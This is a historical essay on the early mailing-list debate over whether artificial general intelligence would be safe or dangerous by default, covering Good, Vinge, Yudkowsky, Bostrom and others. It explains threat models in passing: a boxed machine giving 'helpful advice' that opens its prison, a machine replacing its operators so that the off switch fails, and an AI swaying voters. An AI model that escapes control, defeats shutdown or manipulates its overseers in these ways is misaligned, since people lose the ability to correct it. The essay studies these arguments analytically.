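# The early debate on whether artificial general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default

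## The question and the people who argued about it

The early debate on the safety of artificial general intelligence began in the 1990s, mostly by email. Participants argued about what would happen to people if someone built a machine that could reason and learn across most domains as well as a human, but took no special care over what the machine would try to do. Some thought such a machine would be safe by default, meaning that it would probably do no catastrophic harm even without special safety work. Others thought it would be dangerous by default and would probably do such harm without that work, whether or not it bore anyone ill will. Several of them thought the likely harm was human extinction.

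The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, became common only after the argument had started. The participants mostly wrote "AI" or "transhuman AI". They called a machine far above the human level an "SI", short for superintelligence, or a "Power", a word from the novels of Vernor Vinge.

### The lists, the institute and the participants

The debate began on the Extropians list, the mailing list of the Extropy Institute. Most subscribers were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond their present limits. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, dates the list to 1991 and notes that subscribers agreed to keep its early discussions private. The public archive starts in 1996, so readers can follow the argument from that year. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a page introducing a tool for reading that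 archive, lists Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and Eric Drexler, the theorist of nanotechnology (machinery built atom by atom), among the members.

In *LIST*, the founding notice of a smaller rival list, Yudkowsky (1999) passed on three complaints from members of the Extropians list: it had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. The new list was for people who wanted to bring about greater-than-human intelligence as fast as possible. It left philosophy, ethics and morality almost entirely to the Extropians, so the question of whether a superhuman machine would be good was off-topic.

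From 2000 onward, much of the debate moved to SL4, a moderated mailing list about superintelligent AI and risks to human survival. The name stands for "Shock Level Four". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the list's first email to 6 February 2000. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one.

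On 27 July 2000 Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its original purpose was to get an AI built, though some readers will know it only for its warnings. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, had asked for such an institute so that an AI could be built by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wanted AI to arrive first. Safety entered the programme soon afterwards. When the institute obtained its charity status, Yudkowsky, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, listed "Friendly AI" as one of the institute's three subjects, meaning an AI designed so that its goals benefit people and continue to do so as it changes itself.

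Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer still in his teens when the public archive begins, is the central figure, partly because he changed sides. He at first believed that a superintelligence would discover objective morality, which holds regardless of what anyone wants or believes. Nick Bostrom was a Swedish philosopher who later made the subject respectable in universities. Robin Hanson, an economist, distrusted forecasts of sudden change that lacked a model of growth. Billy Brown, a regular on the Extropians list, argued with Yudkowsky over his plans for AI. Eugene Leitl, a chemist by training, was another regular on the list. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, wanted AI to learn to value human happiness and governments to regulate it. Ben Goertzel was trying to build an AGI himself, first at the company Webmind, and for some years also held the title of Director of Research at the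 Singularity Institute.

### Four terms

A *seed AI* is an AI designed to improve its own code and to keep doing so as it becomes more capable. Yudkowsky considered the best existing example to be Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko consisted largely of rules of thumb, some of which could rewrite others. One rule changed "investigate extreme cases" into "investigate cases close to extremes". Eurisko gave a concrete example of a program modifying itself, though it never came near general intelligence.

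A *superintelligence* is an intelligence far beyond the best human minds in almost every field. Speed alone is not enough to make a mind superintelligent. Vinge gave the example of a dog's mind running very fast, which might not reach one human insight even after a thousand years' worth of thought.

In a *hard takeoff*, a machine goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within minutes to months, too fast for people to respond. For example, a laboratory might leave a program with the ability of a good graduate student running over a long weekend and find on Tuesday that nobody on the staff can follow what it is doing. A slow or soft takeoff takes years or decades. Usage varied, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the institute's first long treatment of safety, defined a hard takeoff as one that takes days or hours.

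A *supergoal* is a goal that an AI pursues for its own sake, as opposed to a subgoal, which it pursues as a means. For example, an AI that controls traffic might have the supergoal of minimising accidents. If driving on the right minimises accidents, sending cars to the right is a subgoal. The AI will drop that subgoal if it learns that the left is safer, but this discovery gives it no reason to drop the supergoal. Much of the debate concerns what an AI's supergoals would be, and who or what would determine them.

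### What the community started from

The debate started from two texts. The older is a paper by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing during the war. Good (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

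Good briefly argues that machine intelligence would increase, but he doesn't say how fast, and he assumes that each improvement makes the next one no harder to find. Safety depends entirely on his proviso about docility, which people who quote the passage often cut. According to a Gizmodo article on Good, they also tend to omit the paper's first sentence, in which he wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Both sides of the debate could therefore draw on his paper.

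Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took up what Good had left alone. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. He denied that such a machine would be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Drexler had proposed confining such machines with physical barriers or built-in rules, but Vinge thought both would fail. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A week for the masters would be some 19,000 years for the prisoner, ample time to devise "helpful advice" that happens to open the door. He argued that any rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine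 less able than an unrestricted one, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous model. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome and did not claim to know how likely it was.

In September 1998 the Extropians spent two weeks discussing Vinge's idea. In the selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge distinguishes hard from soft takeoffs and ranks a very hard one as the most probable future. He ranks second a future with no Singularity, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of their software. Hanson replied that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy might double about every two years, and he doubted that this was fast enough for what Vinge had in mind. He also complained that many people expected a big, fast change but few agreed on what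 it was or why they expected it.

### The claim in four premises

Hanson's complaint applies to the claim of danger too. For years nobody on the lists set it out as an argument with numbered steps. Goertzel was still saying in 2010, in an essay carried by the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), that he had found no clear statement of it and had to construct one himself. The version below is likewise a reconstruction, from what several people wrote at different times:

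1. An AGI could quickly become too powerful to stop.
2. Intelligence does not by itself fix goals.
3. Most goals, pursued with great power, leave no room for people.
4. Ordinary development does not reliably produce the exceptions.

If all four hold, an AGI built without special care will probably end in catastrophe.

The first premise comes from Good and Vinge, and it is a matter of degree. In a May 2003 message, Goertzel divided the participants into those who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and those who expected a soft one, which would leave time for regulation and careful peer review. He forecast a "semi-hard" takeoff himself and did not find it very reassuring. Dropping the assumption of a hard takeoff weakens the argument but does not show that AGI would be safe, since people can also lose control of something slowly.

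People who disagreed on other questions accepted the second premise. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, attacked the Singularity Institute's designs and its opposition to regulation, yet he wrote flatly that values and intelligence are independent. He reasoned that almost any value gives unlimited intelligence something to work on, unless it is as narrow as winning at noughts and crosses, where a fixed procedure already plays perfectly. The premise implies only that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, not that intelligent machines will have bad ones.

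The stock example for the third claim was an AI whose only task is to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. More computing power improves its chances, so it turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, and the human race dies in the process. This requires no hostility to people, only a goal that gives their survival no weight. Yudkowsky recalled first hearing this example from Minsky. The claim's weak point is the word "most", which assumes some way of counting possible goals. Nobody has a natural way to count them, and engineers don't pick goals at random from all the possible ones.

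That is why the argument for danger depends so heavily on the fourth premise. The first three show at most that an AGI *could* be disastrous and that a carelessly chosen goal would tend to be. Developers choose goals with some purpose in mind, test the results and discard programs that misbehave. Anyone who thinks AGI would be dangerous by default has to show that this normal process would still fail in the one case where nobody gets a second try. *Creating Friendly AI* was the first long attempt to show this.

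A conclusion that needs four premises is also less probable than any one of them. Someone who gives the first premise 80%, and each later one 80% assuming the earlier ones are true, gets a 41% probability of catastrophe by this route. That person thinks every premise is likely but does not think AGI is dangerous by default, if "by default" means "probably". Other routes to catastrophe would raise the figure. But much of the disagreement between the alarmed and the unconvinced could come from modest differences in the probabilities they give each premise, even if they do not flatly disagree about any of them.

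### Four things "safe by default" could mean

People who expected AGI to be safe without special work held at least four different views, and they often switched between them during an argument.

Some meant that the AI will be *good*, because a sufficiently intelligent mind comes to see what is right and acts on it. This view, which Yudkowsky himself held in the 1990s, denies the second premise. Others meant that the AI will *obey*, because programs generally do what their makers tell them and customers will not pay for one that doesn't. This view disputes the fourth premise, since it expects ordinary development to produce obedience. Goodness and obedience can conflict, because a good AI might refuse an order. The safety of an obedient AI also depends on who gives the orders.

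A more modest claim was that the AI would have no reason to harm us. The argument was that hatred, ambition and fear of death are products of evolution, so a machine that never evolved would lack them. This is an objection to the third premise. It works against the robot rebellions in films, but not against the Riemann case, which does not depend on hatred or ambition.

Finally, some relied on *other agents to restrain the AI*. Yudkowsky warned designers against the usual forms of this assumption: that an AI must cooperate with humans to achieve anything in the world economy, whatever its supergoals, and that someone can always switch off the first version. The view's main appeal is that it needs no theory of what the AI wants. But it depends entirely on the first premise being false, because other agents can restrain an AI only while they are strong enough to do so.

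Evidence for one of these is rarely evidence for another. A program's skill at following instructions is weak evidence that a more intelligent successor would be good, and competition among many AIs may keep each of them in check even if none is obedient. Good's own writings show how easily these ideas are confused. In 1959, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, he said the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". By the mid-1960s his condition was that the machine be docile. In 1970 he considered an off switch but distrusted it, because the machine could recommend its own operators, have them well paid, and then replace them with robots. He concluded that people should keep an eye on the machine's motivation, which is close to his 1959 position.

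### What counts as special effort

Both "safe by default" and "dangerous by default" refer to an AGI built without special effort, but there is no fixed standard for what counts as special effort. Every useful program has a goal that someone gave it. An engineer who programs a traffic controller to avoid collisions is in one sense doing safety work and in another just finishing the product, since a traffic controller that causes collisions is worthless. Good's 1959 advice to give a machine the aim of serving human beings is ambiguous in the same way. It could describe a special precaution or just what any manufacturer wants from a machine.

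The meaning of the claim that AGI would be dangerous by default depends heavily on what counts as the default. If "no special effort" means that the builders give no thought to how the machine will affect people, few on either side would have called the result safe, and the claim has little bearing on what real developers would do. If it means the care that a competent company would take anyway to make a working product, the claim is substantial, and the answer depends on facts about engineering and markets that nobody had in 2000. Goertzel attributed the broadest reading to the institute's circle, with any design short of provable safety counting as the default. On that reading, Hibbard's plan to train machines on human happiness under government supervision would still be dangerous. Hibbard put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, so he and the institute both expected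 disaster from the default but disagreed about what it included.

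## 1996–1999: would a superintelligence discover the right values by itself?

Before he co-founded the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky thought it was dangerous to make a special effort to give an AI good values. He argued on the Extropians list from 1996 to 1999 that a programmer who tried would probably wreck the AI, whereas an AI free to look for the right values would find them and act on them. Nick Bostrom's objections of December 1998 already contain the core of the later case against this view.

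### The first version

On 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" (*Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, 1996). He had come across the idea of the Singularity in a library copy of Vinge's *True Names* and, as he recalled in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. The essay offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. He called it "interim" because nobody knew the real meaning of life, and he thought the best thing to do in the meantime was to create minds that could work it out.

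Two weeks later Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, gave his reasons. Every goal, he wrote, has a value and a justification. Someone might cross a room to fetch a tissue because they want to blow their nose, but they have no reason to cross it if a tissue is already at hand. Anyone who traces such justifications upward ends either at a drive that evolution installed, such as the dislike of an itch, or at something they were brought up with and never questioned. Yudkowsky thought the evolved drives had no justification. He defined the Meaning of Life as a goal that justifies itself, and compared it to the First Cause in theology. He saw no reason for such a goal to vary between observers, so it would apply to every mind. A mind that routinely questioned all its goals would arrive at the same idea, and would then either find the Meaning or keep looking for it. He concluded that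 "the Powers will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

Yudkowsky defined a self-justifying goal but gave no argument that one exists. The promise of survival also depended on a separate belief that human lives have objective meaning. He said this belief rested only partly on faith, but that he had not published his other reasons. If human lives had no such meaning, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground people up for spare atoms. By 1998 he still held the first half of his conclusion but had dropped the second.

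### The chain of logic

Yudkowsky (1998) gave the fullest statement on 3 December 1998, when a subscriber named Alejandro Dubrovsky asked him what chain of logic led him to want the Singularity. His answer had three steps.

He began with a mind that has no goals. Either at least one goal has a value other than zero, or every goal has a value of zero. Write *p* for the probability that something has value, and V(A) for the value of an action A if something does. The expected value of A is then

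*p* × V(A) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* × V(A).

If *p* is the probability that something matters and V is an action's value in that case, the expected values of actions A and B differ by *p* × (V(A) − V(B)). (The notation is not Yudkowsky's.) A smaller *p* shrinks that difference but never reverses it, so as long as *p* is above zero, a rational mind can choose as though it were certain that something matters. Yudkowsky added that this does not prove that anything does.

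The mind now has a goal that has some value, but its content is unknown. The third step adds two claims about the world, that a superintelligence is the best way to find out what has value and that it would try to act on what it found. If both are true, creating a superintelligence is worth doing whatever the goal turns out to be.

The chain depends on two assumptions. The first, which he labelled LA1, is that an objective morality exists and is the same for every observer. He expected it to be as strange as quantum physics. The second, RA1, reads "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you."

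Several subscribers attacked the argument within days. Dubrovsky asked why discovering life's meaning should be a good thing, since it might be a bad one. On 4 December Yudkowsky (1998) replied that nobody could say whether life was good or bad, but that it was good without qualification for a superintelligence to find out and act accordingly. Hal Finney, a programmer and long-standing subscriber, pointed out that there are infinitely many ways of ranking actions. He asked what could single one out as the objective morality, or whether there was such a thing. Yudkowsky (1998) said the only honest answer was "I don't know". He compared the problem to physical reality, where one description of the world is true and the others are false, though nobody can explain why anything exists.

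In a passage quoted by Dan Fabulich (1998), Yudkowsky compared the space of choices to a flat landscape, because people can't perceive value or test by experiment whether one choice is better than another. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to hand the problem to a greater mind. But Fabulich (1998) had already objected, "Just because you're superintelligent doesn't mean you're transcendent." The objection seems right if nothing anyone can observe bears on what is good, because a greater mind would then have no more to work with than a lesser one. A better physicist learns more from the same measurements, but only because there are measurements. Yudkowsky's best candidate for evidence was conscious experience, because pleasure and pain might be real instances of positive and negative value. A superintelligence could study those, but people would then already know a little about morality, which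 RA1 seems to deny.

The weakest step in the argument is setting the second term to zero. Yudkowsky treated a world without objective morality as one in which nothing is at stake, and so ignored it. Most people would still prefer not to die in such a world. For them the second term isn't zero, *p* does not drop out, and the case for hurrying depends on how likely objective morality is. He partly recognised this, and defended LA1 by saying that if it was false he could do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to behave as if it was true. That defence works only for people who share his wishes. Another subscriber, Paul Hughes, had written that he would choose his own survival over logic every time. Yudkowsky (1998) told Hughes that he was embracing "genetic puppet strings", and added that if there were no real answers, Yudkowsky's own were as good as anyone's, which is equally true of Hughes's.

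### Why the makers should not choose the values

Yudkowsky had set out the design that went with this philosophy three months earlier in "Coding a Transhuman AI", a long document about how to build a seed AI. Yudkowsky (1998) posted its table of contents to the list in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*. One section is titled "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", a reference to the built-in laws against harming people that robots obey in Isaac Asimov's stories. The directive was that programmers should never let arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals enter the AI.

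Michael Lorrey suggested a rule telling the AI to pursue its own long-term rational self-interest. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: AI Prime Directive* that the rule was a "coercion" unless the AI could have thought of it by itself, using only logic. In another post from September 1998, he insisted that he was speaking as a programmer, not as a moral philosopher, and that Lorrey's good intentions were exactly what worried him.

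Damien Broderick, a science-fiction writer, doubted that anyone could apply the directive. He asked how a limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky (1998) took this as an invitation to build in any coercion one liked. But Broderick's doubt does not depend on that conclusion, because the programmer must initially decide which goals count as arbitrary.

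Yudkowsky also admitted that the AI would need a goal from the start. As Yudkowsky (1998) told a correspondent on 15 September, an AI with no goal does nothing at all, so it would lack the will to reason its way to one. The first goal therefore had to be one that the AI could have come up with itself and could later reconsider, namely the interim goal of finding out what has value. He also wanted precautions. A draft section that Yudkowsky (1999) quoted in March, in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, describes the AI as fallible and lists warnings for it, for example that a human should review any tampering with the goal system. The programmer would give the AI these warnings as knowledge rather than commands.

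Yudkowsky expected imposed values to fail for an engineering reason. A seed AI rewrites itself repeatedly, and its goals have to survive every rewrite. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) argued that a goal with reasons behind it is more likely to survive, because if one revision drops it, the AI can derive it again from what it still knows. If a revision drops a goal that a programmer simply inserted, he argued, the AI has no way to recover it. He gave an 85% chance that at some level of intelligence the justified goals are certain to prevail, at least in AIs that humans could design. Even if no such level existed, he was nearly certain that they would prevail. For the same reason, he scoffed at transhumanists who expected to go on enjoying chocolate once they became superintelligent.

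In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined two AIs with the same architecture. The first, which he assigned to Bostrom, has "maximise joy" as an initial goal, with the justification left blank. The second, his own, has the interim goal and the reasoning that supports it. Both have precautions against harming humans, and at first they make the same choices. Then each AI redesigns its goal system. Yudkowsky had realised that day that a separate goal system only stores the results of past reasoning to avoid repeating it, and does so rather clumsily, so an intelligent AI might well replace it. His own AI can translate its goal into the new system because the reasons for the goal are spread through its knowledge. Bostrom's AI may decide that the unexplained goal was an artefact of a bad storage method and leave it behind. After that, Yudkowsky wrote, "Lord knows" what it will do.

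The example is good evidence that a goal is fragile when nothing else in the system supports it. Yudkowsky's own surprise is part of that evidence, since a week earlier he would not have foreseen the redesign that causes the trouble. The example is much weaker evidence that an AI would drift towards the *correct* goals. The builder of the joy-maximising AI could store its goal in many places and record why it was there. An AI that judged redesigns by its present goal would also have a reason to reject any that lost that goal. Yudkowsky assumed that the AI would judge its goals by how well it could justify them, but a programmer also has to put in a preference for justified goals.

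### One chance in ten thousand

On 6 December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) replied to Bostrom that a mistake in the values people gave an AI would either cancel out or amplify. If the AI's thinking converged on the truth, it would correct the mistake along the way, and the imposed values would have been unnecessary. If its thinking didn't converge, each version of the AI would use faulty values to judge the changes that produced the next one, so the fault would grow along with the intelligence. (That is the most natural reading of his phrase "positive feedback into intelligence and insanity".) He thought people would then live, with luck, in a world of mad genies who obey every order, or otherwise in a hell beyond anyone's ability to imagine.

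He allowed that he could be wrong. If the alternative was extermination, he gave a 1% chance that coercing the AI could bring people into "paradise" instead. But he thought an AI with fixed values would not be enough, because people would keep enhancing their own intelligence and become superintelligences without those values. Someone would have to forbid enhancement or impose the same constraints on human minds. He divided the chance by another 100 for the difficulty of making constraints last in people, even if they worked in AIs, which left one chance in 10,000.

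Both figures are hunches. More important, Yudkowsky gave no comparable figure for human survival under his own plan. One chance in 10,000 is a poor bet only if there is a better alternative, and the one he offered was an outcome that would be right regardless of who survived.

### Right, but not necessarily safe

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky wrote that the fate of humanity depended on three questions: whether a superintelligence has any use for more matter or power, whether it considers humans valuable, and, if it does, whether it would upgrade them by force. If it needs atoms and places no value on people, "we're dead". In the other cases, people become superintelligences themselves, remain human in some protected place, or are left alone. He said that he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions and that they changed from month to month. He now admitted that he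 had no idea what "ethical" meant when he called the Powers ethical, and that the ultimate good could mean breaking down all of humanity for spare atoms.

He repeated this to the list on 7 December. Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that when he predicted the Powers would be ethical, he had really predicted beings with purposes he could not foresee and "no reason not to flatten anything in their way". He had also predicted that this would be good, and that people would approve of it if they were intelligent enough. He denied wanting to exterminate anyone. In a passage that Hughes (1998) quoted, he said only that he was willing to accept that extermination might be ethically correct, and that he would leave the decision to superintelligence. *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999) expresses the same attitude, describing humanity's role in the cosmos as becoming or creating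 its successors.

So although Yudkowsky believed that a superintelligence would be good, he did not believe that AGI was safe by default, and he had no settled opinion about whether people would survive. He wanted to hurry anyway because he thought delay was worse. As technology improves, he had told Hughes, destroying the world takes fewer and fewer resources, until one person with nanotechnology can do it. Waiting also prolongs the risk of nuclear war.

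### Bostrom's replies

Bostrom (1998), then at the London School of Economics, joined the discussion on 4 December with *Re: Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?*. He called the argument interesting but unsound, because RA1 was false. He argued that people may lack certain and detailed knowledge of morality, but it doesn't follow that they know nothing about it. Probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and could write down many more such statements.

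If people already know some moral truths, the last step of the argument fails, because they can't treat the value of their choices as entirely unknown until a superintelligence works it out. For example, if it is better for people now alive to have a chance of surviving the Singularity, anyone deciding how fast to push for it has to take that into account. If postponing it by a year would greatly increase everyone's chance of survival, Bostrom felt "pretty sure" that waiting was right. He anticipated the objection that the wish to survive is an arbitrary product of evolution, and replied that the laws of physics may be arbitrary too but are still real. "Good" is a word in a human language, so it would not be surprising if its meaning were related to human concerns.

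Yudkowsky (1998) answered the same day. He would not say he *knew* that torture for fun was wrong, only that it was "with at least 90% probability, not right". The waiting year did not change his mind. He argued that if letting people survive is the moral thing to do, the same reasoning will bind the superintelligences, unless that reasoning is mistaken. If morality did not bind them at all, he wrote, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out except to try. He suggested leaving the moral obligations to the superintelligences.

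Yudkowsky feared that human morality was wrong as well as arbitrary. He suggested that five hundred years earlier, someone could have defended the flat Earth in Bostrom's words, by saying that "true" is only a word in a human language. But people corrected their view of the Earth with observations, and Yudkowsky had told the list that nobody had any observations about value.

The two nearly agreed on the point about knowledge. Bostrom said that his argument worked just as well with probabilities instead of certainties, and on 6 December Yudkowsky (1998) replied that in that case they were "basically in agreement". This was a larger concession than he made it sound, because even probable opinions about what is good bear on whether to wait and what to build.

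Bostrom's second objection was more damaging, and Yudkowsky quoted it in full in his reply of 6 December. Bostrom was not at all certain that a superintelligent being would be moral. Some very intelligent people are very wicked, he argued, and he did not see why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He accepted that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but thought that whether it acted on that recognition would depend on how much weight it gave to morality when it made plans. He concluded that designers should build strong moral drives into superintelligences and connect those drives to a moral system that places a great value on human survival.

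Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that a mind that can recognise the good but also has fixed values may find that the two conflict, and might then try to remove the source of the conflict. He wanted to be as far away as the Magellanic Clouds when that happened. He also asked Bostrom to define "human". If the definition were too rigid, an AI charged with keeping humans alive could do so for billions of years while they screamed, without letting them change in any way or even relieve their boredom, which he considered worse than a quick death. He compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, and said that people who tried to slow it down might be run over.

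On 7 December, Bostrom (1998) set out his proposal more exactly. People should define a moral system that places great value on human survival and humans' gradual development into posthumans, and give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. They did not need to foresee every case, because a superintelligence could work out how they meant the system to apply. He admitted that people might be finished if they got the system wrong. But he thought the endless screaming unlikely, and thought safeguards could make it even less likely, such as a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision. He said people should climb onto the truck early, before it picked up speed, and try to get into the driver's seat.

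Yudkowsky had also said that it would be immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to people. Bostrom answered that even if favouring human survival was slightly immoral, people should do it anyway because they want to survive, and nobody could ask them to vote for their own martyrdom. He added that the universe has enough resources to keep a few inefficient humans. He also argued that even someone with Yudkowsky's outlook should want kindness ensured as a precaution, because if human life turned out to have great moral value and a selfish superintelligence had already destroyed it, the result would be hundreds of times worse than anything Hitler did.

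The next day John Clark, another subscriber, objected that nobody could control a far more intelligent being by hardwiring its actions. Bostrom (1998) agreed in *Re: Singularity: AI Morality* that coercion was the wrong method. He wanted people to choose a superintelligence's values wisely enough that it would not want to hurt anyone: "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." He and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they used the word "coercion" differently. Yudkowsky applied it to any goal that the AI could not have reached by logic, while Bostrom applied it only to forcing a mind to act against what it wants.

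### Where each plan could fail

*Singularity Analysis* gives a moderate probability to there being no objective morality. It predicts that a superintelligence would then lose its interim goal and stop acting once it was certain that every goal had zero value. Yudkowsky did not worry about this case because he thought nothing mattered in it. But the machine would first spend some time searching for the meaning of life, and extra computing power would be as useful for that search as for finding a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Unless its precautions held, it could take the solar system apart before learning that there was nothing to find. Bostrom's plan avoids this problem because it needs only a moral system that people can define and a machine that wants to follow it. On 11 December, Bostrom (1998) told Dubrovsky that he was not claiming that objective truths in ethics exist.

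Another possibility is that there is an objective morality, but knowing it motivates only those who already care about it. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is possible. Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation with it, and externalists deny this. (Yudkowsky used "Externalism" for something else, his two assumptions LA1 and RA1.) Bostrom's wicked geniuses are some evidence for the externalist side, but they aren't decisive, since such people may have false beliefs about what is right, or may have some motivation to do it but a stronger motivation to do something else.

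Yudkowsky's design avoids the problem by having the programmer tell the AI to seek the correct answers and act on them. But then the motivation comes from the programmer. This weakens his claim that a superintelligence will do what is right to the claim that it will do so if somebody builds it to, which is close to Bostrom's view. The two still disagreed about which goal people should give it. Yudkowsky wanted "do whatever is right", while Bostrom wanted a particular morality that included human survival. If an AI began with any other goal, Yudkowsky's only reason to expect it to do right was his argument that unjustified goals die out.

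The third case, a mistaken definition of "human", is the hardest one for Bostrom. His superintelligence would understand what its makers had meant by the word, but by his own argument it wouldn't necessarily care. If it had a strong desire to apply the definition as written, it would do so even though it knew they had meant something else. The designers therefore have to give it a desire to follow their intentions, and they have to get that desire right the first time. Democratic override helps only if the machine correctly identifies who may vote, which depends on the same definition of a human or human descendant that may be wrong. A machine that valued the outcome of votes could also learn to sway the voters.

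Yudkowsky and Bostrom had therefore each found a real problem in the other's plan, and neither fully answered the other's objection. Yudkowsky later changed his mind and decided that designers must make an AI benevolent on purpose. He and Bostrom eventually co-wrote a paper, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom kept to his distinction in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He allowed that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of finding things out, but said its designers would still choose its original motivations. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he generalized this idea and named it the *orthogonality thesis*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal (his term for a supergoal).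 On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, almost every point would represent a possible mind. The qualifier "more or less" allows for a few exceptions, such as a very simple mind, which can't hold a very complicated goal.

This thesis is the second premise in the strongest form of the argument for danger. Bostrom used "intelligence" narrowly to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis doesn't require rejecting objective morality. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be a superb planner and still lack whatever it takes to grasp them.

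Moral realists, who believe in such facts, object mainly to this point. They argue that understanding that cruelty is wrong means seeing a reason not to be cruel. A mind that sees a decisive reason and isn't moved by it is to that extent irrational, and a superintelligence is supposed to reason better than anyone. It can also do whatever people can, so it could presumably ask, as people can, whether its own final goal was worth pursuing. On this view, Bostrom makes his thesis true by defining "intelligence" so narrowly that it excludes the kind of thinking that would correct bad goals.

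*The Super-Intelligence (SI) speaks*, an online post written as an imaginary dialogue, makes a bolder version of the argument. A machine from the year 2100 tells a character called EY that universal values are implicit in all successful thinking. It says that nobody can choose well between theories without a sense of beauty, so any truly general intelligence is friendly by logical necessity. EY objects that you can't teach morality to a rock. The post is a weak source and mostly asserts its conclusion. Even if scientific reasoning does require a taste for simple theories, that taste is very different from concern for people.

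The more careful objection has a partial answer. The argument for danger requires only a machine that can plan better than people, which Bostrom's narrow definition covers, and not one that is rational in the full sense. To rule such a machine out, the realist has to show that nobody can build a planner that strong without also building a mind that sees moral reasons and is moved by them. That is a much stronger claim than that moral facts exist, and it is partly about engineering. Even a realist who established it would have no assurance that a superintelligence that does what is right would keep human beings alive, which was Yudkowsky's position in December 1998.

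## 1998–2008: limited tools, many AIs and gradual growth as sources of safety

In December 1998, Yudkowsky and Bostrom disagreed about which values a superintelligence should start with, but both assumed that someone would build a mind with purposes of its own. Billy Brown asked why anyone should build such a mind, and wanted a machine too limited to be dangerous. Robin Hanson put more weight on conditions outside the machine, namely rivals of similar strength and growth that he expected to be gradual.

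### A tool that stops when it has finished

On 7 December, Brown agreed with Yudkowsky that no group of humans could impose lasting artificial constraints on a complex program that rewrites itself. He took this as a reason not to build one yet. He wrote that a seed AI was extremely dangerous, and he thought that building one would also require solving the problem of consciousness first. He proposed three changes to the design in Yudkowsky's "Coding a Transhuman AI". The AI would have a single arbitrary top-level goal and stop running once it achieved that goal. It would lack full self-awareness, so its modules could exchange information but none would have the job of thinking about thought. It could write and modify other programs but not recode itself while running.

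Brown described the result as "a very powerful tool, rather than a sentient being". He expected that people could build it much sooner than a seed AI and that it would improve less steeply. It could still help to write better AIs, and it might help people enhance their own intelligence early enough to prevent an AI from taking over the world.

Yudkowsky replied about three hours later. He doubted that a single goal would keep the machine simple, because a useful tool has to break problems into smaller ones, which already requires a system of goals and subgoals. He also thought the programmer might be wrong about where the goals are. An AI with a tidy goal module could bypass it in practice and reach its decisions through chains of prediction that start from the top goal. He thought this could happen because it is hard to draw a firm line between a goal and a statement about a goal.

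He did not mention a more obvious gap, which is that a stopping rule limits only what a machine does after it succeeds. The AI in the Riemann Hypothesis example also has one goal and could stop once it had its proof, but by then it has used up the solar system. Before the machine reaches its goal, the safety Brown described depended on the other two restrictions, which limit what the machine can do.

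Yudkowsky thought the ban on self-awareness was hard even to define. If module A can reason about module B, and B about A, then the system is already reasoning about itself. A program also has to learn from its own performance. When a chess program moves a rook and loses, the fault may lie in the move or in how the program chose it, and a program that considers the second possibility is observing itself. He doubted that self-awareness would emerge spontaneously, and worried more that programmers would code it without realising.

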